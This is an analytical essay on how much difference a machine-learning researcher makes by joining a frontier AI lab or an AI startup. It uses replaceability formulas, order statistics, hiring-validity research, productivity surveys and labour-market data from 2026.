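# The counterfactual impact of a researcher who joins a frontier AI lab or an AI startup

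## What counterfactual impact means for a job choice

A machine-learning researcher has job offers from a ten-person AI startup and a frontier lab, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general AI models. She would like her work to do some good, or at least no harm, and she wants to know how much difference her choice would make. She has to consider more than the work she would do in each job, because if she turns the lab down, it may hire somebody else, who may do much the same work.

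Writers on careers distinguish direct impact from counterfactual impact. Direct impact is the good or harm that a person's work in a job does, regardless of who else would have done it. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the person takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. The gap between the two depends largely on replaceability, the degree to which someone else hired for the job would have done it as well. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money), defines replaceability by comparison with the "next most likely candidate". This may not be the second-best applicant, since employers do not always hire in order of ability.

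*‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, a 2015 article from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, uses the common example of a surgeon. The surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations and seems to have saved 100 lives. But if the surgeon had gone into another line of work, someone else would probably have taken the post and performed operations too, so the counterfactual impact is less than 100 lives. Most of the disagreement about replaceability is over how much less, which the example doesn't settle.

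### The idea in career advice

Replaceability was one of the main ideas 80,000 Hours put forward when it began in 2012. It helped explain why the visible results of a job are a poor measure of the difference a person makes. It also supported "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. A charity that loses an applicant can often hire another, but few people give away 30% of their income, so a donor's money very likely would not have reached charity otherwise. The organisation also sometimes used the idea to partly defend taking jobs that might do harm.

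By 2015, 80,000 Hours thought people were misusing the argument that someone else would do a job anyway. Some used it to ignore the harm in a job, say in certain parts of finance, while others used it to talk themselves out of working at excellent charities. The argument shows that counterfactual impact is smaller than direct impact, but not how much smaller. If half of a large benefit or harm remains after accounting for what a replacement would have done, it is still large.

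The article gave three reasons to expect the discount to be smaller, or at least less certain, than people assumed. First, the employer might find nobody else at the same salary, which would make the person irreplaceable. Second, the person with the offer is presumably the top candidate, and so likely to outperform the runner-up, perhaps by a lot. Third, the runner-up can do something useful elsewhere, with what the article called "complicated ripple effects". The article included no measurements to support these reasons. Its evidence that good people are scarce was that organisations often say so, which is some evidence of scarcity but doesn't show how far ahead of the next candidate a particular applicant is.

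Then came an apology. The organisation had sometimes presented "a misleadingly simple view", in which people need only compare themselves with whoever would have taken the job instead and in which direct impact typically comes out near zero. It had also been slow to correct this after noticing the misuse. The article's worry was that some readers had turned away from valuable jobs as a result, including jobs at 80,000 Hours itself. It did not withdraw the underlying point: someone who takes a beneficial job and does it worse than the replacement would have done can make things worse overall. (It also raised a moral objection to excusing harm this way, which is a separate matter from the size of the effect.)

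Its advice was to investigate the particular case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire you, or else to base the choice on more reliable considerations, namely the importance of the organisation's work, personal fit, and career capital (the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that help a person do more later).

That second option is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether a job is worth taking at all, but it is less helpful to the researcher with two offers. If replacement halved her direct impact at both employers, their ranking would stay the same and she could ignore replacement. The ranking can change when the discount differs between employers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her direct impact would be 100 at the lab and 40 at the startup, and that someone else would supply 80% of the first and 30% of the second. Her counterfactual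 impact is then 20 at the lab and 28 at the startup, so the startup now ranks higher.

### Four ways to count

Part of the confusion arises because people count impact in at least four ways. The differences show up in a toy labour market with three equally useful research posts and four researchers, who would produce 10, 9, 7 and 4 units of good work a year. The best three get the posts and produce 26 units in total. If the best researcher leaves the field, the fourth gets a job and the total falls to 20.

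The naive count credits the best researcher with all 10 units. A single comparison subtracts what her immediate successor would have produced in her post, 9 units, and leaves her with 1. This is the version 80,000 Hours apologised for, and here it is badly wrong, because it overlooks that the successor had to leave a post which someone weaker then filled. A third method compares her with the replacement-level person, the one who only just gets into the field. That gives 10 minus 4, or 6, which matches the actual drop from 26 to 20. (Baseball statisticians do something similar when they rate players against the substitute a team could call up.)

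The fourth way is to compare everything that happens in one world with everything that happens in the other. This gives the right answer by definition, but nobody can compute it. In the toy market it agrees with the replacement-level count only because the example assumes that the fourth researcher does nothing of value while out of the field. If he would otherwise have been teaching, and his teaching was worth 3 units, the true difference is 9. The replacement-level method also depends on how "the field" is defined, because the weakest person who can get a job in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) may be a different person from the weakest who can get one in machine learning generally. It also assumes that vacancies fill promptly all the way down the line, which they may not.

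### A formula for the difference

The full comparison can't be carried out, but it can be broken into pieces that a person has some hope of estimating. Call the person whom the employer would have hired if the researcher had declined the displaced candidate. The counterfactual impact of taking the job, D, is then

D = m·v·(q − p·q') + p·r + o

where:

- q is the researcher's quality in this particular job, on a scale where zero means no useful work.
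- q' is the quality of the displaced candidate in the same job, on the same scale.
- p is the chance that the employer would fill the post anyway.
- m is the output the employer gains from each unit of quality, which depends on things like computing power, colleagues and how much one more person can add.
- v is the value to the world of a unit of that output, and it is negative if the work does harm.
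- r is the value of what the displaced candidate does instead, allowing for anyone that candidate displaces in turn.
- o is the value of what only this researcher would do, such as donating, objecting to a decision from the inside, or using the experience in some later job.

The formula is the value of what happens if she takes the job minus the value of what happens if she declines. If she takes it, her work is worth m·v·q, the displaced candidate does something else worth r, and she adds o. If she declines, there is a chance p that the candidate takes the post and produces m·v·q' instead of r, and a chance 1 − p that the post stays empty and the candidate still produces r. Taking the job therefore adds r only if the post would otherwise have been filled, which is why r is multiplied by p. The same p can account for delay: if the post would stand empty for six months of a two-year job, p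 over that period is about three quarters.

The three reasons in the 2015 article correspond to p, to the gap between q and q', and to r. In the surgeon example, suppose quality is measured in lives saved, so that m·v equals 1, and the second surgeon would have saved 95 of the 100 patients. If the hospital would certainly have hired the second surgeon, who would otherwise have done nothing of value, the first surgeon's counterfactual impact is 5 lives. If the chance of hiring was only 80%, the impact is 100 − (0.8 × 95), or 24 lives. When two candidates are close in quality, a modest chance that the post would go unfilled can matter more than the difference in skill between them.

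If the second surgeon instead goes to a hospital that had no surgeon and saves 95 lives there, the first surgeon's impact goes back up to 100, whatever p is. In general, when r equals m·v·q', the terms in p cancel and D is the full direct impact plus o. So a discount for replaceability assumes that the displaced candidate's other options are worth less than the job in question. People who invoke replaceability rarely argue for this assumption, which will be true in some fields and false in others.

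A negative v reverses the sign of the first term. A better researcher in a harmful job does more harm, and one who is worse than the expected replacement does some good by keeping a more able person out. The term r can also be negative if the displaced candidate does harm elsewhere.

Treating output as linear in quality, so that a researcher who is twice as good gets twice as much done, is an approximation. Some results may be impossible for any number of weaker researchers to achieve, and extra talent may be wasted where the bottleneck is research compute, the computing power a company spends on experiments and training. The approximation is probably harmless for two candidates of similar quality, but it is less reliable when they differ widely or when one hire decides whether a small company's product works at all.

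To compare two offers, the researcher uses the formula to calculate D for each against the same baseline, in which she takes neither job. Every variable in the formula can differ between employers, including q, since the same person may be an outstanding engineer at one and an ordinary one at the other.

### The employers in late 2026

The frontier labs are now large companies. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration filing. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.2 billion on personnel and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI had about 4,500 people in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report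 that cited two anonymous sources and was relayed by Tetley (2026). Google DeepMind had 5,600 people, up from 2,500 two years earlier, according to Woo's *Google DeepMind* (2025), an organisation chart last updated in September 2025. The lab has probably grown since, because Fortune (2026), using data from the talent-tracking firm Zeki, reported that it was still hiring about two research and advanced-engineering staff for each one who left, down from about twelve to one in 2023.

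These totals include salespeople, lawyers and other staff, so one researcher is a larger share of the research effort than of the payroll. A small share can also still have a large effect. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November and ended its first day of trading worth $1.27 trillion. That is about $240 million per employee, and a ten-person startup would need a valuation of $2.4 billion to match it. But this average doesn't measure what the next hire adds, and market value is a poor guide to v. A company's stated purpose doesn't determine v either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, legally bound to weigh its stockholders' interests against those of the people it affects and against its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly,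 but this doesn't establish whether its work does good.

"AI startup" covers at least three different kinds of business. Some are new labs that train their own models. Others build products, such as an assistant for lawyers or accountants, on models that someone else has trained, and a third kind sells safety tools. A safety company can be small and still work on the largest models. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire and Apollo Research among four outside organisations that would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Goodfire develops methods for inspecting the inside of models, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. For a researcher at such a firm, much of v may depend on what a frontier lab does with the findings.

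A successful new lab does not stay at ten people for long. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that by late 2023 Cohere, which develops language models, had grown from 150 to 275 people within the year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 over the same year. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Anthropic broke away from OpenAI only five years before its stock-market listing. An early joiner (a non-founder employed there in the first year) who stayed had accepted a startup offer and ended up working at a frontier lab.

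## How much better the person hired is than the next candidate

When an employer is certain to fill a post, p is 1 and the first part of the formula reduces to m·v·(q − q'). The researcher's effect on the work then depends on how much better she is than the displaced candidate. Nobody observes this gap directly, because only one of them does the job, but we can roughly estimate it from how many people applied, how many the employer is hiring, how much applicants differ and how well the employer can tell them apart.

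Suppose the applicants line up from best to worst. Statisticians call the score at each place in the line an order statistic, and its expected value depends on the size of the pool and on the distribution the applicants come from. The expected gap between the top two has a fairly simple formula. Pick any score x. It falls inside the gap if exactly one applicant scores above x and everyone else scores below it. If F(x) is the share of the population scoring below x, this happens in a pool of n applicants with probability n·(1 − F(x))·F(x)^(n − 1). Adding up over all values of x gives

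expected gap = ∫ n·(1 − F(x))·F(x)^(n − 1) dx

Raising F(x) to a high power gives almost zero unless F(x) is close to 1, so the gap between the top two applicants depends only on the top end of the distribution, especially how quickly people thin out there. In a normal distribution (the bell curve, which height roughly follows), they thin out faster and faster the higher you go. The gap therefore narrows as more people apply, from about 0.54 standard deviations with 10 applicants to 0.36 with 100 and 0.29 with 1,000.

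### Bell curves and long tails

The gap between the best applicant and the second-best depends on how ability is distributed, which may not be a bell curve. *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) used a spreadsheet to simulate random applicant pools under two distributions. When ability was normally distributed, the gap shrank quickly as more people applied and levelled out at around 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the best applicant was usually a modest setback. The gap grew with the number of applicants when ability followed a log-normal distribution.

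If output follows a log-normal distribution, its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most people produce little and a few produce a great deal, as with incomes or academic citations. Someone z standard deviations above the middle of the curve produces e^(σz) times as much as the median person, where σ (sigma) sets the spread. Someone one standard deviation above the middle therefore produces about 1.5 times as much as the median person if σ = 0.4, and about 2.7 times if σ = 1.

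As a log-normal pool grows, the top two applicants get closer together in z, as in the normal case, but they also move further out in the tail, where each step in z adds more output. 80,000 Hours found that these two effects cancel at a σ of about 0.4, so the gap stays the same however many people apply. The formula also gives a steady expected gap at σ = 0.4, close to 0.4 times the median person's output whether 10 people apply or 1,000. At σ = 1, the expected gap rises from about 2.6 times median output with 10 applicants to about 4.6 times with 100.

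So a large number of applicants doesn't by itself show that the person hired is replaceable. But the gap grows only in absolute terms. The best applicant's typical lead over the runner-up still shrinks as a proportion, and at σ = 1 it falls from about 70% with 10 applicants to about 40% with 100. A researcher who wants to know what share of her direct impact the runner-up wouldn't have had needs the proportional lead, which falls as the number of applicants grows in both kinds of distribution.

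80,000 Hours was unsure whether output in research jobs follows a normal distribution or one with a longer tail. It had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, but suspected that the most difficult and creative work has a longer tail. It also warned that measures such as citation counts probably exaggerate the differences between researchers. Applicants may also vary less in ability than the population, since people who would be terrible at a job rarely apply for it, and those who are far too good for it look for more senior ones.

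### One post or ten

Suppose that the ability of 100 applicants is normally distributed and, for now, that employers can measure it perfectly. On average, the best applicant is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the second best 2.15, the fifth 1.7 and the eleventh 1.25. If a startup is hiring one person and the best applicant turns it down, it hires the second best, who is on average about 0.36 standard deviations less able.

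Now suppose a frontier lab is hiring ten people from the same pool, and the fifth best turns it down. The lab hires the other nine and the eleventh best, so the total score of its hires falls by about 0.44, the difference between the fifth's score (1.69) and the eleventh's (1.25). The sixth best may well take the project the fifth would have done, with everyone below moving up a place, but the total falls by the same amount however the lab assigns people.

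In this example, only the bottom half of the lab's batch of ten recruits are more replaceable than the single person the startup picks. The lab loses 1.26 if its best recruit declines and 0.06 if its tenth best does. The average over all ten is 0.48, which is more than the startup loses. People are replaceable when they are near the hiring bar, meaning the quality of the weakest candidate an employer is willing to hire. An employer that hires in bulk takes on some people near the bar and others well above it.

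This explains a disagreement that 80,000 Hours found among employers. Many said that losing their top candidate would be a serious loss, but one said it had lots of similarly good applicants and found it hard to choose between them. That employer was trying to hire ten people at once, so it was choosing between the candidates ranked around tenth and eleventh. The gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two in the log-normal simulation, and it is about a sixth in the normal example above.

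The two employers are unlikely to have identical applicant pools. If only 20 people apply to the startup, the expected gap between its top two is 0.46 rather than 0.36. If 1,000 apply to the lab for the same ten posts, the expected gap between the fifth hire and their replacement is about 0.3 rather than 0.44. If a lab keeps hiring faster than its pool of plausible applicants refills, it will also use up the best ones first, and the top candidates in each later round will be closer together.

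A researcher with an offer from a lab usually doesn't know how far above the hiring bar she was. If she has no other information, the batch average of 0.48 is a better guess than the 0.06 for someone who barely got in.

### How well hiring tests predict performance

Employers can't measure ability perfectly, so they rank candidates on interviews, coding tests and past work. If the hiring score has a correlation of ρ with later performance, and both follow bell curves, then the gap between two candidates' job performance will on average be ρ times the gap between their scores, with each gap measured in standard deviations.

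Industrial psychologists have been estimating ρ for decades, and their estimates have recently come down. Employers only observe how well people perform after hiring them, and the people they hire may differ from each other less than the applicants did. This narrower range weakens the correlation in the data, so researchers adjust it upwards. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual adjustment was often much too large. Researchers had calculated it from studies that tested applicants, then applied it to studies that tested existing employees, which made up about 80% of the total and in which the range usually narrows only a little.

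With the revised method, structured interviews (in which every candidate gets the same planned questions) have the highest average correlation with job performance, at 0.42. Tests of job knowledge come next at 0.40. The estimate for work samples, which include the practical exercises common in software hiring, falls from 0.54 to 0.33, and the estimate for unstructured interviews falls from 0.38 to 0.19. Most employers combine several methods. Sackett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.47 across all possible combinations of five common methods, including each used alone.

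If selection scores have a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, the startup's loss of 0.36 in score becomes an expected loss of 0.15 standard deviations in actual performance, and the lab's loss of 0.44 becomes 0.18. With unstructured interviews, the expected losses are only 0.07 and 0.08. Even at a correlation of 0.42, a runner-up who scored 0.36 below the winner would turn out to be the better employee about 45% of the time.

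These correlations are averages over jobs in general, and nobody seems to have estimated them separately for AI research. The correlation for structured interviews averages 0.42 across settings, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so it is much higher for some employers and much lower for others. Other psychologists think the new estimates are too low because they leave out adjustments that might be justified. But using the old figure of 0.54 for work samples would raise the startup's expected loss only to 0.19. A long work trial, or a track record that other researchers in the field know well, might predict performance better than any of these methods.

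The true difference between the person hired and the runner-up may still be very large if tests are poor and people differ a lot. But nobody knows which of them is better, so the large gains and large losses mostly cancel in the average. Somebody deciding whether to accept an offer would use that average in the formula, unless she has good evidence about herself that the employer lacked.

### How widely AI researchers differ

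How much a gap of 0.15 standard deviations matters depends on how much more work a standard deviation represents. If the best AI researchers were only slightly more productive than ordinary ones, the gap would hardly matter.

*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an article by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that differences in researchers' pay don't show how much they differ in ability. According to the article, the top researchers at frontier labs earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues and perhaps over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc. It explains this with what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which small differences in quality produce large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and a larger number of slightly worse people can't make up for it. For example,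 Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the London Olympics by only 0.12 seconds, but few people remember who came second.

AI research seems to meet both conditions. A better model reaches every user of the product, and a lab has enough computing power for only a limited number of experiments. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them and a merely very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two. The superstar is 1.5 times as good but may earn many times as much. Top researchers also earn more because they manage teams and know the results of expensive experiments that rival labs haven't run. The article's author knows of no good way to measure a researcher's quality.

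The most direct figures come from asking current and former lab employees. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) examines how much a company could gain if AI systems matched its best researchers. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom had since left, how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. They had guessed a factor of four. The median of the eight answers was 6.25, including a factor of 3.25 from better choice of experiments.

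These answers give a rough value of σ if we assume that ability at the company is log-normal and that it has about 1,000 researchers, which puts the best researcher about 3.2 standard deviations above the median. A factor of 6.25 then implies a σ of about 0.57, and a factor of 3.25 implies 0.36. These estimates are shaky because they rest on the opinions of eight friends. The question was also about replacing everybody at once, which isn't the same as comparing two individuals, and people already at a lab probably differ less in ability than the people who apply.

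A later forecasting model from the same group puts a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median in "research taste", which implies a σ of about 0.42. This is weak confirmation because, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*, a test of research judgment, forecasters had until then set their figures for taste by expert judgment. One of the model's builders has also cited answers from twelve people as evidence on the shape of the distribution. In those answers, the step from the 90th percentile to the top was about as large, per standard deviation, as the step from the median to the top. This is consistent with a log-normal distribution, but twelve answers are too few to rule out many alternatives.

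Research taste is the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the part that concerns experiments. They gave researchers eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The researchers only described experiments, and the same AI coding agent carried them out for everybody, using a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn defined taste as efficiency, so somebody who reaches a given score with half the computing time has twice the taste. To compare AI models with humans, they recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

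The AI models are compared with the best attempt, so the comparison doesn't show how much human experts differ from each other, but it does show how much the answer depends on the measure. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading AI models on these tasks has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. A researcher who is three times as good as a colleague at saving computing power may therefore get only modestly better results. The tasks may also be too short to show the kind of ability that would put a few researchers far ahead of the rest. Of the humans' final submissions, 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe, 8% changed the structure of some component, and none was a real invention.

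The best AI model on TasteVal, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. If every researcher can get experiment designs of that quality from a model, differences between people in this skill should matter less than they did when Kokotajlo and Lifland asked their question. But Epoch AI expects differences in pay and productivity to grow, because it thinks people with deep intuitions and management experience will get the most out of large numbers of AI agents. TasteVal's tasks came with a clear score and a problem already chosen, so the results don't show which effect is larger.

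### Putting the pieces together

The table shows the estimated share of a person's expected output that the employer would lose if she declined. The estimates use the two values of σ from the lab survey, the pool of 100 applicants, and a correlation of 0.42 between the hiring score and the logarithm of output. The startup hires one person and the lab hires ten.

| Who declines | Gap in hiring score | Expected gap in performance | Output lost if σ = 0.36 | Output lost if σ = 0.57 |
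|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup's only hire | 0.36 | 0.15 | 5% | 8% |
| Lab's best hire | 1.26 | 0.53 | 17% | 26% |
| Lab's fifth-best hire | 0.44 | 0.18 | 6% | 10% |
| Lab's tenth-best hire | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1% | 1% |

The performance column is in standard deviations, and the percentages are shares of what the person who declines would have produced. They cover only the difference in skill, not the chance that the post stays empty or what the displaced candidate does elsewhere. Even at σ = 1, which is well above anything the survey suggests, the startup would lose about 14% and the lab about 17% if its fifth-best hire declined. On these assumptions, most of the work gets done anyway, and the two employers differ much less than the top and bottom of the lab's list do.

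### What employers think they would lose

Employers tend to give much larger figures. The best-known ones come from the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, for which the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a meeting for leaders of organisations that support the effective altruism movement. Respondents said how much money they would need to receive, in a typical hiring round, to be as willing to hire their second choice as their first. The median answer was $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. A few very high answers pulled the averages up to $88,737 and $455,278.

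The leaders also said how much money would make them indifferent between filling the post and leaving it empty. The averages were $272,222 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one, so the gap between first and second choice is about a third of the value of filling the post. One recruiter with more than six years' experience at an effective-altruism organisation could not remember a case in which the top two candidates were indistinguishable, and guessed that the top candidate might often be twice as impactful as the next. But someone who hires mostly for operations jobs at another organisation said they usually end up making a fairly arbitrary choice between several good people.

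A gap of a third between the best candidate and the runner-up is hard to reconcile with the order statistics. With 100 applicants and perfect hiring tests, the runner-up would be a third less valuable than the best candidate only if σ, the standard deviation of log productivity, were about 1.1. If the tests had a correlation of 0.42 with performance, σ would have to be about 2.7, which would mean that a person one standard deviation above the median does roughly 15 times as much as the median person. For the best candidate to be twice as good as the runner-up, σ would have to be about 1.9 even with perfect tests.

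Several things suggest that the leaders' answers are too high. They had half an hour for the whole survey, and some said that the questions were too difficult or that they might have answered differently with more time. Individual answers to each question typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. The leaders probably pictured their first choices as real people they had since worked with, while the second choices were more abstract. They also have some interest in believing, and in telling applicants, that their staff are hard to replace. And since they hardly ever hire the second choice when they can get the first, they have little chance to find out if they were wrong.

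The way they framed their answers may also inflate the fraction. An organisation that leaves a post empty saves a salary, so the $272,222 is presumably the employee's value after costs. If salary and other costs came to $100,000, the work itself would be worth $372,222, and the gap between first and second choice would be 24% of that rather than 33%.

Critics of the survey also object that hiring processes can't rank people so finely. One critic compared these processes with the SAT, the American university entrance test. The SAT has many questions, has been refined for decades and has a reliability of around 0.9. Even so, the difference between two people's scores on a section had a standard error of 40 to 45 points in 2010, on a scale from 200 to 800. The test therefore probably couldn't identify the best student in a large group of good ones. Most hiring rounds have fewer questions and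 more subjective marking. If an employer ran the same round five times and got three or four different winners, it would be strange to believe that any one of them was much better than the rest.

This is a good objection to the claim that the winner of a large, close contest is twice as good as the runner-up, but it has less force when there are few serious contenders. The relevant n is the number of people who could plausibly do the job, and for a senior or specialised post that may be three, even if 100 people apply. The expected gap between the best and second best of three is 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the gap for 100. With ordinary hiring tests, a σ of about 1.1 is then enough to make the winner's lead worth a third of the output. That is still a wide spread, but it's no longer absurd for leadership jobs like those the survey covered.

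A startup that needs somebody who has already trained large models, or who knows one method of inspecting them, may also have few plausible candidates. A frontier lab filling a general research-engineering post probably has many more. The researcher could ask both employers how many finalists they would have been happy to hire. They can answer that more truthfully than a question about how much better she is than the next candidate, and with less room for flattery.

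## Whether the post would be filled, and where the other candidate goes

When the researcher is one of five finalists an employer would happily hire, the chance p that it would fill her post without her depends on how many of them it hires. If it has only one post, p is close to 1, because one of the other four would get the job if she declined. If it hires all five, p is 0, because no other finalist is left to take her place.

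If a hospital has a budget for six surgeons, a seventh good applicant may change who works there, but not how many. Another employer may hire everyone above its bar and keep looking for more, so each new applicant above the bar adds one person to the staff. The formula for D then simplifies to m·v·q + o, which is the researcher's direct impact, with no discount for replaceability, plus whatever only she would do.

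Few employers fit either description exactly. A lab with a fixed budget this year may get a bigger one next year because it met so many good applicants. A lab that hires everyone above its bar may raise the bar when many good people apply, in which case one more strong applicant displaces someone who would otherwise have just qualified.

### When one more person enters the field

The case in between follows from supply and demand. Suppose someone who would otherwise have worked in another field becomes an AI researcher. At current pay, there is now one more researcher than there are posts. Pay falls slightly, so employers hire slightly more researchers, and some people who were only just willing to do the work go elsewhere. The number of employed researchers rises, but by less than one.

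How much less depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand for labour, η, is the percentage by which employers increase the number of researchers they want when pay falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work drops when pay falls by 1%. If the field has L researchers and pay falls by a small fraction x, employers want ηLx more people and εLx people leave. Pay stops falling when the new posts and the departures together make room for the newcomer:

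ηLx + εLx = 1

This gives x = 1/(L(η + ε)). The rise in employment is the number of new posts, ηLx, so

rise in employment = η/(η + ε)

L cancels out, so the size of the field doesn't matter. In a field of 1,000 researchers with η = 2 and ε = 0.5, a newcomer lowers pay by 0.04%, employers create 0.8 of a post, and 0.2 of a person leaves. These fractions are averages over many newcomers. With η = 0.5 and ε = 1.5, pay falls by 0.05%, employers create 0.25 of a post, and 0.75 of a person leaves. A fixed number of posts corresponds to η = 0, which gives a rise of zero. An employer that hires everybody above its bar at the going rate has an infinite η, which gives a rise of one.

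For the field as a whole, ε/(η + ε) replaces p, and r is the value of whatever the person who leaves the field does next. This ratio can differ a lot from p at a single employer. Even if a lab is certain to fill its post, the field may still lose most of a researcher, because the lab's second choice leaves a vacancy at a startup, which the startup may never fill.

The formula assumes that all researchers are equally good and that pay adjusts freely. It also applies only to someone who enters or leaves the field. If the researcher with two offers will work in AI either way, her choice doesn't change the supply of researchers, only who works where.

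### How German firms replaced workers who died

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied how employers respond to losing somebody by looking at workers who died. Resignations would be misleading, because people often leave firms that are already in trouble and may have wanted fewer staff anyway. They used German social security records to find 33,983 people who died between 1980 and 2007 while working full-time at firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees. To keep only unexpected deaths, they excluded people aged 65 or over and anyone who had spent time in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. They then compared each firm with a similar one where a worker of the same age, sex and education, on similar pay, had not died.

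The firms replaced people, but slowly. At the first annual count, on average about six months after the death, they were short by 0.34 of a worker compared with the other firms. A year later they were short by 0.12, and from then on the difference was indistinguishable from zero. If the gap closed smoothly between those dates, a firm lost roughly half a year of one person's work over two years, which would make p about three quarters for a two-year job.

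After a worker died, full-time coworkers earned €187 (about 0.6%) more on average in the following year and were slightly more likely to stay at the firm. Over five years the raises added up to €4,241 per death, about 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings. If a firm could immediately hire an equally good replacement at the usual wage, it would have no reason to pay its other workers more.

Jäger and colleagues used these raises to estimate the cost of replacing a worker. A firm that is one worker short can hire or pay more to keep its current staff, and it should do both until an extra worker costs the same either way. What it pays to keep people therefore shows roughly what hiring would cost. Their estimates range from 65% to 278% of an annual salary, and the lowest allows for coworkers having worked longer hours. Surveys of firms' recruitment and training costs usually put the figure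 at about one month's pay. The new estimates are higher partly because they include delays and the time a newcomer takes to learn the job or prove unsuitable.

The exact figures depend heavily on the model. One version puts the cost at 440% of salary, but only by assuming that new employees earn minus €63,000 a year. A simpler calculation in the paper is more reassuring. Firms paid each coworker an extra €534 over five years for an extra 0.022 years of work, which is about €24,300 per full year, a little less than an average salary.

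Replacing people seems to have been harder where their skills were scarce. Coworkers in the same occupation gained €187 in areas where few people did that work and €122 where many did, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The estimated replacement cost was about twice as high where few did. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, coworkers in other occupations tended to earn less, as you would expect if the specialist had been making them more productive. High local unemployment didn't seem to help firms, and raises were if anything larger there, perhaps because firms had to sort through more unsuitable applicants.

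With about 14 employees on average, these firms were much closer in size to an AI startup than to a frontier lab. But the typical worker who died was a 46-year-old man with an apprenticeship who had been at the firm for nine years. A researcher who declines an offer takes no knowledge of the company with her, and the employer can still call the other finalists. The delay and cost should therefore be smaller than after a death, unless her skills are unusually rare, so 278% of an AI researcher's salary is not a good estimate of the cost of replacing her. A small firm will probably fill a gap eventually, but this may take months, and longer for specialists.

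### Are the labs short of posts or of people?

AI companies pay as though they are short of people. In 2025 Meta offered packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff costs now exceed $100,000 per person per month. Startups are competing too, with smaller sums. Serval, which had 100 engineering posts to fill in autumn 2026, offered signing bonuses of $30,000 and another $30,000 to any employee who referred a successful candidate, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). An employer with plenty of acceptable candidates for each post wouldn't need to offer such sums.

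The biggest offers are weak evidence about ordinary posts. 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an essay on AI salaries, that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. The premium follows whichever skill is the bottleneck at the time.

Pay has also risen for ordinary researchers. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* quotes an employee of a large Chinese technology company as saying that the least an ordinary algorithm researcher would accept was over 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), up from over 1 million the year before. When pay doubles in a year and the number of capable people doesn't grow nearly as fast, ε is low, at least in the short run. With ε = 0.2, one more researcher adds 0.71 to employment even if η is only 0.5. Over a few years, more people can train or switch from other fields, so ε should rise and the share should fall.

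Application numbers seem to support the opposite conclusion, but a low acceptance rate is ambiguous. Leonstaff, a recruiter's blog, estimates that Anthropic accepts under 1% of applicants for machine-learning research posts, although the company publishes no figures. A lab could reject 99% of applicants because it has few posts or because its bar is very high, and only in the first case would the rejected include many people it would have liked to hire. Applications have also become a worse measure of competition. Bronsdon (2026), in *The AI Hiring Doom Loop*, reports that applications are up 239% at Greenhouse, a hiring platform used by employers of all kinds.

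Growth in staff is better evidence. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates that research and engineering staff have been growing about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. A company that doubles its research staff every year doesn't have a fixed number of posts for long, and hiring one good person this month probably won't stop it from hiring another next month. This isn't conclusive, since a lab could budget to double its staff and fill exactly the number of posts it budgeted for.

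Meta looks more like an employer with a fixed number of posts. According to figures in 宁's essay, it hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Nolan reports three arrivals at Meta for each departure in 2025, but from a different dataset that includes engineers, so Meta may have been growing in other technical roles.

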